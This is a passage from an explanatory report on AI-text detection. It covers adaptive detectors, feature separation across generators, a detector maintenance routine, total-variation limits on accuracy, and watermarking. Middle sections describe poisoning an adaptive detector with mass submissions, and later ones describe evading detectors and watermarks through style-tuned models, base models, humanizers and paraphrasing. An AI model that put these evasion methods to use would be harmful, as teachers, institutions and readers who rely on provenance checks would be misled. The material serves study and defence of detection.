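The method relies on AI texts being similar to one another. Ren and colleagues mention two professors who asked students to admit to unauthorised AI use and received many replies containing the phrase "sincerely apologize". One such reply would prove nothing, but the repetition suggests that many students had asked a chatbot to write the apology. A detector that classifies each text separately can't use this evidence.

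Training one of these detectors takes about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. Ren and colleagues also tried a method that avoids full retraining. The network first learns to classify texts and to fill in hidden words. In use, it keeps training on incoming texts, but only to fill in hidden words, which needs no labels. The classification layer stays fixed, but both tasks share the rest of the network, so this training also changes how the network represents new texts for classification. The method worked on a stream that was half human and half rewritten AI text, in batches as small as 64 sentences or two abstracts.

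### What adaptation needs from a batch

The batch needs enough AI texts that resemble one another. In the three-round contest, AI wrote 75% of the sentences in the unlabelled training set, and in most of the other experiments it wrote about half. Ren and colleagues varied the amount of AI text from none to 15,000 sentences, alongside 5,000 human ones, and found that a relatively small amount was enough to beat the fixed detector by a wide margin. A real batch may contain far fewer similar AI texts. If chatbots wrote 25 of a school's 500 essays and students had used six different tools, there would be only about four essays from each tool. A company that receives millions of texts is in a far better position to adapt than a school.

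The estimate in step 3 also requires a range of scores that only human texts reach. If 30 of the AI texts in the example scored above 0.8, 15% of the batch would exceed that threshold, and the estimated human share would be 15/30, or 50%. The developer would then set aside 500 texts, at least 100 of them AI. This error grows as AI text becomes harder to separate from human text.

If a common kind of human writing is missing from the known human texts, the method will treat it as the output of a new AI model. In an experiment on RAID, Ren and colleagues trained detectors with human text from one domain and tested them on another. The table shows the share of human texts that each detector wrongly flagged as AI-written.

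| Human training texts | Test texts | Fixed detector | Adapted detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | News | 87% | 86% |
| Reviews | Reddit posts | 89% | 87% |
| Books | Abstracts | 76% | 33% |
| News | Recipes | 90% | 35% |
| Reddit posts | Reviews | 88% | 34% |

Adaptation helped in three of five cases, but even then the detector wrongly flagged about a third of human texts. The test was harsh because the adapted detector's batch contained AI text from the new domain but no human text from it. The adapted detector's AUROC was 0.86 to 0.97, compared with 0.61 to 0.80 for the fixed detector, so it ranked the texts much better and mainly had the wrong threshold. A developer would need some verified human text from the new domain to correct the threshold.

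Adapting the detector isn't always worthwhile. Against most of RAID's standard alterations, such as misspellings and swapped synonyms, the fixed detector caught 98% or 99% of AI text and the adapted one caught slightly less. The one large gain was on text with letters replaced by lookalikes, where detection rose from 60% to 100%.

### If someone floods the batch

Because the method learns from whatever people submit, someone could distort it on purpose. Ren and colleagues warn that adaptation may be vulnerable to this data poisoning, but they don't test whether it is.

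Suppose a few accounts submit 3,000 old, human-written sermons to a detector whose known human texts include no sermons. The method would probably label them "AI" because they are numerous, similar to one another and unlike the known human texts. A priest who later submitted an original sermon could be falsely accused of using AI. Other mass submissions could push the estimated human share too high, and the detector would then train on too little of the AI text in the batch. Mass submissions of ordinary human writing would do less harm because the estimate would adjust, but the AI texts would make up a smaller part of the batch.

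A developer can limit the damage by capping how many texts each account contributes and by removing near-duplicates. Each adapted version should also pass a test on a fixed set of labelled texts before it replaces the old one. Keeping labelled human and AI texts in the training data should help too. Ren and colleagues tested a version that does this, and they expect the best practical system to combine a well-trained commercial detector with adaptation. They leave open how much weight to give old labelled texts when the new unlabelled ones seem to contradict them.

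### Scheduled retraining and features that last

With scheduled retraining, the developer knows who wrote every training text and can test each version before release. It works well for public models, which anyone can use to generate labelled examples. Its weaknesses are the delay, as with GPT 5.4, and the need to know which tools people use.

The timing seems to matter more than the method. Ren and colleagues tried ConDA, an older technique that trains on labelled text from one language model and unlabelled text from another. ConDA worked well when the unlabelled text came from the model it was tested on, but poorly on models whose text was not in its training data at all.

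A detector might need fewer updates if it relied only on features that all AI text shares. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, tried to separate such features from the habits of particular generators. Their network turns each text into two sets of numbers. One is for deciding whether AI wrote the text, and the other is for identifying the generator. Training keeps the two apart in three ways:

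- A penalty limits how much information each set can hold, which discourages the network from storing irrelevant details.
- The program mixes generator features into the detection features, and the network must still label the text correctly.
- In a final stage, each set must succeed at its own task and fail at the other one, so the network removes from the detection features whatever would identify the generator.

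They used text from 20 language models in seven families, training on six families at a time and testing on the seventh. The table compares their method with ordinary training of BERT, the network it builds on.

| Family left out of training | Ordinary BERT | With separated features |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 60.9% | 68.9% |
| GPT | 78.6% | 82.7% |
| OPT | 82.1% | 89.1% |
| LLaMA | 83.1% | 88.0% |
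| GLM | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| BigScience | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| EleutherAI | 96.7% | 97.2% |

The method improved on BERT for every model family, usually by more where BERT was weak. The paper's headline gain of 24.2 percentage points is over Fast-DetectGPT on the GLM family, where the gain over BERT was only 1.7 points. On FLAN-T5, the detector still misclassified nearly a third of texts even with the features separated.

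With the training set fixed at 12,000 texts, training on five families instead of two also raised accuracy on OPT from 73.1% to 83.2%. Ordinary BERT improved too, from 72.8% to 78.1%, so a developer can get part of the benefit just by using more varied generators.

None of the 20 models is newer than GPT-3.5, and Pu and colleagues say they have not systematically examined attacks that adapt to the detector. Simple word changes lowered accuracy on OPT from 89.1% to an average of 72.1%. Better features can reduce the loss of accuracy when a new model appears, before a developer has collected any of its text. But the detector doesn't change between releases, so an opponent can adapt to it.

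### A maintenance routine

A developer could combine these approaches by training on varied generators, retraining when regular tests show a problem, and checking unlabelled submissions for problems the tests miss. The frequencies and limits in this table are illustrative.

| What to monitor | How often | What should trigger action |
|---|---|---|
| 200 texts of each important kind from every new language model | On release | 8 or more misses out of 200 |
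| Fresh output from humanizers on sale | Monthly | A clear drop from the last result for the same tool |
| Newly commissioned human writing | Every few months | More false positives than the agreed limit allows |
| Share of submissions flagged by the current detector and by an adapted copy | Weekly | A widening gap between the two |

The limit of eight misses avoids most false alarms. A detector that catches 99% of a new model's text will miss eight or more out of 200 only about once in a thousand tests, while one that catches 90% will almost always miss at least eight. The test should cover each kind of writing separately and use more than one way of prompting for it, because testing only essays and stories would not have revealed the problem with GPT 5.4's abstracts.

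Commissioned writing is the main expense in keeping a detector current. Confirming a false positive rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 human texts, none of which the detector flags as AI-written. At $20 each, they would cost $60,000. A developer with less money could spend it on texts by the writers whom the detector is most likely to flag wrongly, such as language learners.

The weekly comparison takes little work but can't prove why flag rates change or differ. If the current detector flags more submissions than before, people may be using more AI or their writing may have drifted. If it flags many more than the adapted copy, as the detectors trained on 2020 abstracts did, drift is a plausible cause and the developer should commission human texts to check. If the adapted copy flags more, the current detector may be missing text from a new model or humanizer. The developer can then look for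 shared patterns in the texts on which the two disagree, try to identify the tool and generate labelled examples with it.

Before releasing a retrained version, the developer should compare it with the old one on every kind of text. Pangram says it will never release a model that catches more AI text but produces more false positives overall. A stricter rule would forbid an increase in false positives for any important group of writers.

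Most old training data is worth keeping, including earlier rewrites and texts found by hard example mining, because people still use older language models and a detector can get worse at classifying kinds of text it no longer trains on. Old human text is also useful, but every document needs a date so that the developer can give recent writing more weight and track false positives by year. A fixed set of test texts should never be used for training.

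The developer should also keep old versions of the detector. Pangram replaced version 3.3 after two days with one that divides documents longer than 450 words differently, and three days later it issued a correction that could change up to 3% of predictions. A student who appeals a score from 14 May needs to know which version produced it, and the university needs to be able to rerun that version.

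## How far detection can go as AI text approaches human text

Retraining keeps a detector useful only while AI text differs from human text. If a language model produced every possible text exactly as often as people do, no detector could beat guessing. When the two kinds of text overlap only partly, the highest accuracy any detector could reach, however it is trained, can be calculated from the amount of overlap.

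### The best possible detector

The best possible detector would know exactly how often people write each possible text and how often the AI does. It would attribute each text to the source that produces it more often. It would still make mistakes, because the other source sometimes produces the same text. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) adds up those mistakes to find the lowest possible error rate.

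Suppose hotel reviews differ in only two ways: whether they are tidy and whether they name a member of staff (the numbers are invented).

| Kind of review | Share of human reviews | Share of AI reviews | Best label | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy, no staff named | 15% | 30% | AI | 15% |
| Tidy, staff named | 25% | 30% | AI | 25% |
| Untidy, no staff named | 30% | 20% | Human | 20% |
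| Untidy, staff named | 30% | 20% | Human | 20% |

The last column adds up to 80%, which is the overlap between human and AI reviews. The total variation distance, or TV, is the rest:

TV = 1 − (sum over all texts of the smaller of f_AI(s) and f_human(s))

Here TV is 0.2. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, the best detector's error rate is half the overlap, or 40%, so

highest possible balanced accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

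which is 60% for the hotel reviews. The logistic loss trains a classifier to make this same comparison between f_AI and f_human, so a classifier with unlimited data and ideal training would reach the limit but not pass it.

TV also limits the detection rate at any threshold, because the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2 and a school tolerates 1% false positives, no detector can catch more than 21% of the AI texts. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC. If a detector did as well as TV allows at every false positive rate, the area under its curve would be

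highest possible AUROC = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

or 0.68 when TV is 0.2. Even an ideal detector often falls short of that figure. For the hotel reviews, the best AUROC is about 0.62. To reach 0.68, 20% of AI texts would have to be ones that no person would write, 20% of human texts would have to be ones that no AI would write, and the rest would have to contain no clue at all.

### Estimating the limit from working detectors

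Nobody can calculate TV for real writing because there are too many possible texts. A detector gives a lower bound, because TV is at least its detection rate minus its false positive rate. In Pangram 4's own test, the difference is 99.66% − 0.0041%, so TV between the two collections of text is at least 0.996. If the collections covered different subjects, part of that distance comes from subject rather than authorship.

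The scientific abstracts that Ren and colleagues used were more closely matched. Detectors trained and tested on the same model's text almost always had a balanced accuracy above 89%, mostly on single sentences, so TV is 0.78 or more for one sentence. The theoretical limit on detecting ordinary chatbot text is therefore high, and for whole documents it is close to perfect accuracy. The limit matters in practice only if something brings AI text much closer to human text.

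### How much more text helps

Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to get harder as models improved. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that a detector can make up for a small difference between human and AI text by examining more text. They argue that enough text will separate the human and AI distributions unless the two are identical.

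Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of AI sentences and 40% of human ones. For a single sentence, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2 and the best accuracy is 60%. With more sentences, the best detector counts how many contain the phrase and labels the text as AI if more than half do. The table assumes the sentences are independent.

| Sentences | Accuracy | AI texts caught with at most 1% false positives |
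|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 25 | 85% | 27% |
| 101 | 98% | about 95% |

Twenty-five sentences make an essay of roughly 500 words. A detector with 85% accuracy would miss nearly three-quarters of the AI essays if a school set a strict limit on false positives.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, to reach a target AUROC of A, the best detector needs a number of independent sentences that grows in proportion to

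(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − A))

Because of the square, small differences take many more sentences to detect. If the phrase appeared in 41% of AI sentences instead of 60%, the detector would need about 10,000 sentences, the length of a long novel, to reach the same 85% accuracy.

Their experiments on news and Wikipedia text fit the general pattern, with the AUROC of ready-made detectors rising from around 0.5 to 0.9 as passages got longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages were still easier to classify. A simple classifier's AUROC also rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. If a detector's scores follow bell curves, a second text should raise an AUROC of 0.73 only to about 0.81, so part of the gain probably has another cause.

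### When more text does not help

Sentences in the same document are not independent, because they share an author, a topic and often a single chatbot prompt. Suppose half of the AI texts use the phrase in 80% of their sentences, while the other half use it in 40%, the same rate as people. The average across AI text is still 60%, and one sentence still gives 60% accuracy. But extra sentences help identify only the AI texts that overuse the phrase, so accuracy levels off at 75%, however long the texts are.

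Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for sentences that depend on one another. The number of sentences needed for detection rises with the strength of the dependence and with the number of sentences on each topic. If a whole essay is about one topic, each added sentence also raises the number needed, and the essay may never be long enough. Adding new topics or separate texts helps more than adding sentences on the same topic. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a social media account with many posts, which suits the theory much better than a single essay that a teacher wants to check.

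Very short texts remain the hardest to classify. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram made almost no errors, but they limited that conclusion to "medium-length to long passages", according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), a magazine profile of the company's co-founder. Some short comments, such as "Thanks, that worked", could come from anyone and contain nothing for a detector to learn.

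### The limit differs between groups of writers

Schnell points out that human writing has no single distribution. A child in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language all produce different text. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies the TV limit to this variety. A detector that must keep false positives below 1% for every group can catch at most 1% plus the TV between AI text and the group whose writing is closest to it. If TV were 0.95 for most students but 0.6 for language learners, the detector could catch no more than 61% of the AI essays. A school could set a looser threshold for everyone else, but it would then treat students differently because of their background.

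Language learners need not be the group whose writing is closest to AI text. Schnell cites a study of essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a test for applicants to postgraduate courses. Its detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native speakers. The researchers had built the detectors for that exam and trained them on matching data, so the result doesn't carry over to a general-purpose detector.

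### Whether more capable models write more like people

Sadasivan and colleagues estimated, using models of the GPT-2 era, that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text shrank as models got larger. If that trend had continued, the newest models would be the hardest to detect. But Glickenhaus and colleagues report that the share of a model's texts that Pangram 4 misses is not correlated with the model's release date. Because the company retrains its detector as new models appear, this result suggests only that each generation remains detectable after retraining. An existing detector can still miss a new model's text, as happened with GPT 5.4.

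Better evidence comes from models that nobody trained to detect AI text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose language models who had written a document. Across 24 public datasets, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents. Pangram 4.1, from the company where one of the researchers works, also caught 97% and flagged no human documents. The general-purpose models might have seen some of these datasets in training, but on stories newer than their training cut-offs, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

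The same researchers had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five other models to name the company behind each text. Three of the five correctly identified texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about 98% of the time or more. They described GPT's prose as hedged and full of aphorisms, Claude's endings as quiet, and Gemini's articles as full of clichés and invented quotations. If greater capability alone made models write like people in general, these company styles should be fading.

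How developers train chatbots may explain why chatbot text differs from human text. A base model learns to predict mostly human text, which makes its output more like human writing. The later training that turns it into a chatbot can make it far more useful but also make its prose less like human writing.

### Whether a model can learn to pass as human

Detectors do much worse when people deliberately try to make a model's writing more human. When Epoch AI had models imitate particular authors, the three commercial detectors missed 1% to 5% of the fiction but 24% to 29% of the scientific writing. Pangram did worst on scientific passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro, missing 16 of 33.

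Training a model further to imitate someone reduces detection more than simply asking it to. Ren and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who tuned models to match the style of one author at a time. The detector Pangram caught only 3% of the output. This doesn't show how close the text was to the author's own, because a detector trained on such imitations might find differences that Pangram wasn't trained to find.

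Developers don't need to aim for a human style to get past current detectors. Xu and colleagues had the base and chat versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, continue the same human-written opening sentences. The table shows the average probability that each detector assigned to human authorship.

| Detector | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 96.7% | 30.3% |
| Pangram | 98.8% | 17.1% |

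They found similar gaps with AI-written opening sentences and with another small model, Qwen3-8B.

### Machine authorship or chatbot style

A detector that recognised machine authorship in general should have flagged text from both versions of Llama. Xu and colleagues conclude that commercial detectors mainly recognise traces of instruction tuning. RADAR's detectors also transferred better when their training text came from instruction-tuned models, which is consistent with those models sharing a style.

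Desai and colleagues found signs that this style can pass from one company's models to another's. Their three best judges attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, to Claude. Anthropic has accused the makers of both models of training on Claude's output. Whether or not that explains the result, the judges were recognising a style that more than one model can have.

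However, base models leave their own traces, as OpenAI's GPT-2 detector and Pangram's RAID entry showed. Commercial detectors probably miss base-model text largely because their developers have little reason to train on it. The extra false positives in Pangram's entry suggest that base-model text is also closer to human writing than chatbot text is, so even the best possible detector would do somewhat worse on it.

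Ideas can also be a clue to AI involvement. A test by Desai and colleagues included stories that people had written in their own words from a language model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of these stories and the prose to a person in all of them. A detector trained specifically to recognise AI ideas did so in 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon in only 30%. The sample was small, probably about 50 stories, but the results suggest that text from a model tuned to write human-sounding sentences could still be detected by its plots and arguments.

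### What an adversarial loop can and cannot change

When a detector misses AI text, either the text is too close to human writing or the detector has learned the wrong boundary. Adversarial training can correct the boundary. The last round of the contest run by Ren and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much there was to correct. On the newest rewrites, the detector retrained on earlier rounds had a balanced accuracy of 69.3%, and the adapted detector had 94.4%. Turning the formula around gives

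TV ≥ 2 × 0.944 − 1 = 0.89

So even text rewritten to defeat a detector remained far from human writing. The retrained detector had exploited a difference of only 0.39. A detector with better training data could exploit the other 0.50, and the adapted detector did so using unlabelled examples.

Training a detector cannot raise TV, which depends only on the texts. If the TV between a tuned model's essays and students' essays were 0.2, the detector's balanced accuracy could not exceed 60%, however many rounds of hard example mining it went through. Further training could only bring the detector closer to that ceiling, and pushing it to catch more of the model's essays would produce more false accusations.

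The opponent, by contrast, can lower TV by changing the text. In the idealised game of Goodfellow and colleagues, the generator eventually matches the distribution of human text exactly. A company that retrains its humanizer against each new detector is in a similar position, but its rewrites also have to preserve the customer's meaning, which may keep them well short of a perfect match. A developer can't tell from a low detection rate alone whether TV has become small. Training a new detector on the evasive text is a better test. If the new detector succeeds, the old detector's boundary was wrong. If several well-trained detectors fail, TV may really be small, though a stronger detector could still show otherwise.

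### Signals that do not depend on style

A watermark can raise the limit on detection because it changes the AI text itself. When several words would do equally well, a language model normally picks one using a random number. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark instead picks using a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices fit it. Short, factual or lightly edited passages contain few free choices, so their signal is weak. A match means that Claude probably processed the text, perhaps only to translate it, and the lack of a match doesn't prove that a person wrote it.

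Watermarks are spreading because the EU's AI Act has required AI companies to mark generated content since August 2026. The transition period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*. Few people can check the marks yet. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists watermarks for models from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, but the company offers its text detector only to selected groups such as regulators, journalists and educational organisations. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target of 1% false positives,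 but only 17% once a quarter of the words are changed. Sadasivan and colleagues say that watermarks can't prevent misuse unless every major language model has one.

AI companies could also store everything their models write and search it for passages with the same meaning as a suspect text, as Krishna and colleagues proposed in 2023. This would detect only text from companies that took part, and storing users' conversations raises serious privacy concerns. Sadasivan and colleagues also reduced the accuracy of such a detector from 100% to below 60% by repeatedly paraphrasing the text.

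Writers can instead keep evidence of how they worked, such as drafts, notes and a document's revision history. Schnell warns that people can manipulate some of these records, and that a valid digital signature doesn't prove that the recorded history is true or complete. A teacher who doubts an essay can also question the student about it. Unlike a detector, the teacher can base each question on the last answer and focus on points that someone who hadn't done the work would struggle to explain. The conversation tests understanding more directly than authorship, and a nervous student may do badly even if they wrote the essay.
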